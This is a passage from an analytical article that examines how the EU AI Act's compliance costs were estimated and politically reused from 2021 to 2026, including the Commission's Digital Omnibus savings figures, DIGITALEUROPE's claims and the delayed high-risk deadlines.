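Mueller attributed the 17% to the Commission, whose own estimate was 4% to 5% of the cost of a high-risk system. Applied to all European AI investment from 2021 to 2025, the Commission's rate gives €7 billion to €9 billion. The mix-up was easy to make, since the study has the Commission's name on its cover. Even Tech Monitor's account of the Commission's reply wrongly connects the study with the European Investment Bank. CDI could reasonably have argued that the Commission's rate was too low and the study's was better, but not while presenting the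 study's rate as the Commission's.

Barczentewicz and Mueller replied in December but did not address this point. They cited Haataja and Bryson among the critics who had repeated the 10% share "without supporting evidence".

### What CEPS conceded

CEPS wrote that "reasonable academic arguments" could put the cost of the final Act higher or lower, and that researchers could challenge both the 10% share and the compliance cost per system. It complained that CDI had made no such argument and had instead recombined the study's numbers in a misleading way. This complaint is fair for the €31 billion figure, but less so for the €400,000 figure.

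CEPS referred readers to the study's list of limitations for the uncertainties in its estimates. There, Renda and colleagues report that companies and outside inspectors regarded the figures as "notional" until the law had been in force for some time. Prices could be high in the early years, with few inspectors and many applicants.

They also could not say who would pay when several firms contribute to one system. If a manufacturer bought an AI system and retrained it on its own data, an inspector would probably want to examine both companies' datasets, and the original developer might see no advantage in getting certified. Developers who built on open-source or pre-trained systems might be unable to obtain the required information about the training data. The study's cost per unit describes an average firm and an average system, and Renda and colleagues called their whole exercise "tentative",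 partly because it was difficult to predict how far businesses would rely on pre-trained AI.

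## Cost estimates and their political use, from 2021 to 2026

EU legislators signed the AI Act in June 2024, according to Madiega's *Artificial intelligence act* (2024), a European Parliament briefing. By then they had made changes whose costs neither CEPS nor CDI had estimated. The Commission still based part of its 2025 case for amending the law on the 2021 figures, and an industry association quoted them to legislators as the cost of the Act.

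### What the final Act added and removed

The final Act made fewer systems high-risk. Article 6(3) exempts a system whose use is on the high-risk list if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only does preparatory work. The provider must still document its reasons and register the system. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), published with its proposed amendments, assumed that at most 20% of these systems could qualify. At 20%, a high-risk share of 10% would fall to 8%, and the support study's upper estimate for 2025 would drop from €726 million to about €580 million. The Act also gave firms with fewer than ten employees a simpler way to meet the quality management requirement.

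Other changes added costs. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, inserted a chapter on general-purpose models, such as OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini. The chapter's duties have applied since August 2025. The support study estimated costs for individual AI systems, so its total excludes the cost of these duties. The final Act also requires some users of high-risk systems to assess the systems' effect on fundamental rights, which was not one of the study's five requirements.

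The legislators also required every firm that provides or uses AI to make sure its staff understand it well enough, whatever the system's risk. This "AI literacy" duty costs little per firm but applies to far more firms than the high-risk rules. The European Commission estimates that about 222,750 EU companies with ten or more employees use AI, and that about 7,400 of them provide high-risk systems.

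In November 2025 the Commission wrote that there were "no reliable calculations" of what the Act cost businesses, because most of it did not yet apply. The Commission still had to estimate how much its amendments would save.

### The Commission's savings estimates

The Commission proposed the amendments on 19 November 2025 as the "Digital Omnibus on AI", alongside a second bill on data, privacy and cybersecurity rules. It said in *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) that the measures could save businesses up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. For the AI amendments alone, it estimated savings of €297 million to €433 million a year.

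| Proposed change | Commission's calculation | Yearly saving |
|---|---|---|
| End the literacy duty on firms | 222,750 firms at €1,000 each | €222.75 million |
| Delay high-risk duties until standards or similar tools exist | 34% of €200 million to €600 million | €68 million to €204 million |
| Move some supervision to the Commission's AI Office | 62 fewer full-time officials | €3.7 million |
| Simplify documentation for "small mid-caps", firms just too big to count as small or medium-sized | 1,250 firms at €2,000 each | €2.5 million |
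| End registration of exempted systems | 1,485 firms at €100 each | €148,500 |

The Commission used its own judgement to set the €1,000 figure behind the largest item. It had surveyed companies that had signed the AI Pact, a voluntary pledge to meet parts of the Act early. Of those that answered the question on literacy, 36% put the extra cost at up to €10,000 a year and another 28% put it higher. The Commission chose a much lower average because large companies were overrepresented in the survey and because firms train their staff anyway. Both reasons are sensible, but they do not justify choosing €1,000 over €500, which would reduce the saving by €111 million.

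The estimate for the delay comes from the same survey, which ran for two weeks in September 2025 and drew 44 responses, almost half of them from firms with more than 750 employees. One question was how much more compliance would cost without harmonised standards, the official technical specifications that a firm can follow to be presumed compliant. A fifth of respondents expected costs to rise by at least 80%, 13% expected a rise of 50% to 80%, and 27% expected a rise of 20% to 50%. The remaining 40% gave no figure.

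The Commission calculated an average of 34% from these answers without showing how. Taking 80%, 65% and 35% for the three groups, and zero for the firms that gave no figure, produces exactly 34%, so the Commission seems to have treated "don't know" as "no increase". Leaving those firms out raises the average to 57% and the saving to between €113 million and €340 million. Neither average is very reliable with such a small sample, since the percentages are only possible if 15 or 30 firms answered the question.

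The Commission then applied the 34% to its 2021 totals for compliance and checks, so the result still depends on the old guess about how much AI is high-risk. It also listed the saving as recurring, although the saving lasts only as long as the standards are missing.

The support study's numbers reappear in the item on small mid-caps. The Commission took a quarter off the "about €8,000" that documentation and user information cost per system, which is the sum of the study's €4,390 and €3,627. It also seems to have miscounted the firms. Of the 38,000 small mid-caps it started with, 41% use AI, a third of those also develop it, and a tenth of those developers are high-risk providers. That gives about 520 firms, but the Commission counted 1,250, which is roughly the result without the 41% step. The error is worth about €1.5 million, which hardly matters to the total, but it suggests that nobody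 checked the sums very carefully.

The lack of a savings estimate for the quality management system (QMS) is a more important gap. The Commission proposed extending the simpler version to all small and medium-sized firms and estimated that this would help about 7,000 more companies, but it did not estimate how much they would save. Each €10,000 saved per company would add €70 million to the total savings, about as much as the low estimate for the delay. The QMS was also the main cost that Mueller had accused the Commission of ignoring in 2021.

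The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus* criticised the savings estimates for the whole package as "overly simplistic and one-sided" and warned that negative effects could outweigh the savings. For the AI part, the table readily confirms that the estimates are overly simplistic and one-sided.

The Commission's estimates of the Act's cost rose after 2021. That year, it expected compliance and checks to cost €200 million to €600 million a year. Adding its later figures for AI literacy and missing standards gives roughly €490 million to €1.03 billion, excluding general-purpose models and the quality management system. Even the upper figure is less than a tenth of the €10.9 billion that Mueller had forecast for 2025.

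### DIGITALEUROPE and the 2021 figures

DIGITALEUROPE, a Brussels trade association whose members include 108 large corporations and 41 national associations, wanted deeper changes than the Commission did. Its *Executive Brief* (2025) called for a 50% cut in regulatory burdens and put the annual cost of complying with the AI Act at €3.3 billion, "assuming 10% of AI products are subject to it". A footnote cites the support study.

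The support study's upper estimate for Europe in 2025, with that same 10%, is €726 million. But its method gives €3.3 billion for the whole world (€301 billion of AI spending, times 17.2%, less the 36% business-as-usual discount, times 10%). DIGITALEUROPE does not say which region its figure covers, so it is an inference that the figure is global. Another explanation is hard to find, because the study's European total is only €1.45 billion even with conformity assessment included. If the inference is right, DIGITALEUROPE's figure is about four and a half times too high because it includes AI that nobody sells or uses in Europe.

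The association's director general repeated the number in March 2026, while legislators were negotiating the omnibus. In *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, Bonefeld-Dahl (2026) wrote that "DIGITALEUROPE estimates" a cost of €3.3 billion a year. She did not name the study in that sentence, and her reference list cites only the executive brief. She also described the cost in the present tense, which was wrong because the high-risk duties covered by the study's estimate did not yet apply to anyone.

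The €31 billion appears only in the headline, which an editor may have written. The figures in the article don't add up to it, and costs of €3.3 billion a year would take more than nine years to reach it, but it is CDI's five-year total. The article also warns that compliance costs could cut AI investment by 20% and take up to 40% of a small firm's profits. These warnings closely match two other claims in CDI's 2021 press release, but Bonefeld-Dahl gives no source for either and does not cite CDI. The most likely explanation is that CDI's figures had circulated for so long that people no longer remembered where they came from.

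### The small firm, again

Bonefeld-Dahl also wrote that a company with 50 workers would face initial costs of €320,000 to €600,000. A day earlier, DIGITALEUROPE's *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus* (2026) had given legislators the lower figure as €319,000 and attributed it to "the Commission's own analysis".

The number comes from the support study, so DIGITALEUROPE repeated CDI's mistake of confusing the study with the impact assessment. Bonefeld-Dahl also presented the number as a minimum, although it is the study's maximum for a 50-person firm without a QMS. She was writing about makers of machinery, medical devices and radio equipment, which usually have a QMS already. For a 50-person firm with one, the study's range is €159,000 to €202,000.

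Both texts give a total of €150,000 a year in later costs without showing how it was calculated. That is more than twice the study's estimate of yearly upkeep for a firm of 100 people.

DIGITALEUROPE cites *European AI Standards*, a March 2025 study by Kilian, Jäck and Ebel for the German AI Association, as the source of the €600,000 figure. Bonefeld-Dahl's note divides the €600,000 into €300,000 of annual operating costs, more than €200,000 for certification and €100,000 for personnel. The joint statement describes it as certification, compliance staff and 10% to 20% of managers' time. Certification and managers' time are real costs, and the support study probably understates the cost of managers' time. But most of the €600,000 recurs every year, so it is not an "initial" cost, and if the operating costs include salaries, the total counts the staff twice.

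According to the joint statement, these costs would take 30% to 40% of a small firm's profits. €319,000 is 32% of the €1 million profit that Mueller had assumed, but €600,000 would be 60%, which is above that range.

On the news site Digital Watch, *DIGITALEUROPE urges changes to EU AI Act rules for industry* reported both the €3.3 billion and the €320,000 to €600,000 as the association's estimates, without mentioning the 2021 study. In October 2026, a Korean news article, *EU 고위험 AI 규제 2027년 12월로 미뤘지만…유럽 기업의 미국 추격엔 여전히 부담* (송, 2026), put the cost of compliance at €29,300 per system per year. This is almost certainly the support study's figure of €29,277, rounded, although the law had changed twice since that study.

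### Costs that the totals leave out

Some of industry's arguments were stronger than its estimates of total cost, including its argument about delay. Meta (2026), in its response to a Commission consultation on digital rules, cites a survey of more than 1,000 small technology firms by ACT, a trade group for app developers. The survey found that EU firms lose an average of €26,000 to €53,000 in revenue a year to regulatory delays. For firms directly affected by delays, the loss was €92,000 to €185,000. The survey dates from 2025, when the high-risk duties did not apply, so it covers delays from regulation in general. It also reflects what firms believe they lost. Still, it gives a figure for the cost of delay, which both 2021 papers had given up on estimating.

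DIGITALEUROPE gave examples of abandoned products. One manufacturer kept losing night-time production because animals set off its safety light barriers. It developed an AI camera that could tell animals from people, but dropped the project after looking at the Act's requirements for documentation, testing and monitoring. No estimate of total compliance costs includes this loss, which is the kind that Barczentewicz and Mueller had said would outweigh the other costs. Preventing harm from such a camera is also close to the Act's central purpose, since it could kill a worker by mistaking them for an animal.

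Another case is weaker. According to DIGITALEUROPE, a consultancy abandoned a tool for screening job applicants because testing it for bias required data on ethnicity, and privacy law required each candidate's consent to use that data. But the AI Act already let providers of high-risk systems use such data to detect bias, under strict safeguards. The firm may have found the safeguards unworkable, or it may have misread the law, in which case the loss was real but clearer guidance could have prevented it.

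Meta also raised a problem with estimating compliance costs as a percentage of development cost. With AI, an application that once cost tens of thousands of euros to build can now cost a fraction of that, while the fixed work of compliance stays the same. Meta gives the example of an application that costs €50 to build and €500 to make compliant. The amounts are invented, and most cheap applications are not high-risk, but the support study's 17% figure is now close to useless for those that are.

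### What the legislators adopted

Much of the argument in spring 2026 was about products that EU safety law already covered. The AI Act divides these into Section A, which includes machinery and medical devices, and Section B, which includes cars and aircraft. Section A products must comply with the AI Act directly. The EU writes AI requirements for Section B products into the separate laws that govern them. DIGITALEUROPE wanted all Section A products moved to Section B, and Parliament agreed in March.

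DIGITALEUROPE's *Q&A* (2026) defended the move on cost grounds. It said that manufacturers had to run two separate assessments that "cannot be merged into one", but later acknowledged that the Act makes its requirements part of the existing product assessment. Its stronger, practical point was that only about 20 of the 44 notified bodies for medical devices planned to seek approval under the AI Act, so a firm might struggle to find one to do the combined assessment. Opponents, including 32 organisations that signed an open letter in April, feared a gap in protection. TÜV AI.Lab, which belongs to the certification industry, had found that 11 of the 12 product laws in Section A contained no requirements specific to AI. DIGITALEUROPE pointed out that certifiers would lose business from the move, but that does not make their count wrong.

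Parliament's final position of 16 June replaced its March amendments. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) keeps the two sections but lets the Commission limit particular AI Act duties where a product law already gives equal protection. It also allows notified bodies for Section A products to assess high-risk AI, under certain conditions, for 18 months from 27 July 2026. That period ends in January 2028, about six months before the duties for those products begin, so it mainly helps manufacturers that seek assessment early.

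The regulation also narrows the term "safety component", which helps decide whether AI inside a product is high-risk. AI that only assists users, improves performance or automates a task no longer counts as one. This should lower the share of AI systems classed as high-risk, though the animal-detecting camera would probably still qualify. All small and medium-sized firms can now use the simpler quality management system.

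The legislators did not adopt the Commission's proposal to end firms' AI literacy duty, a change that accounted for at least half of the Commission's estimated savings. The adopted text still requires firms to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but no longer to ensure a sufficient level. Some of the €222.75 million may still be saved, but nobody can say how much. Exempted systems must also still be registered, though with less information. The legislators added a ban on AI systems for making child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, which obliges some providers to install safeguards.

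Raposo (2026) called the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* and said that the EU had only given itself more time. That understates the quality management system provision a little, but the delay is certainly the largest change for most providers.

### High-risk duties from December 2027

The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, as the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reported, six days before the first high-risk duties were due to apply. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives the new dates:

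| High-risk systems | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as recruitment and education | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under EU safety law | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Late standards were a main reason for the delay. The Commission had asked the European standards bodies for them in May 2023, but the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management systems, came out in October 2026, when the rest were still in development.

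Both 2021 forecasts ended in 2025, so they cover five years in which no provider had to meet any high-risk duty. Some firms spent money preparing, but none had to pay the costs that CDI put at €31 billion and CEPS at €2.4 billion. Moving the same figures to later years would not correct them, because the support study's 36% discount for 2025 assumed that firms would by then be in their fourth year under the law. With the current dates, the fourth full year for recruitment software is 2031.
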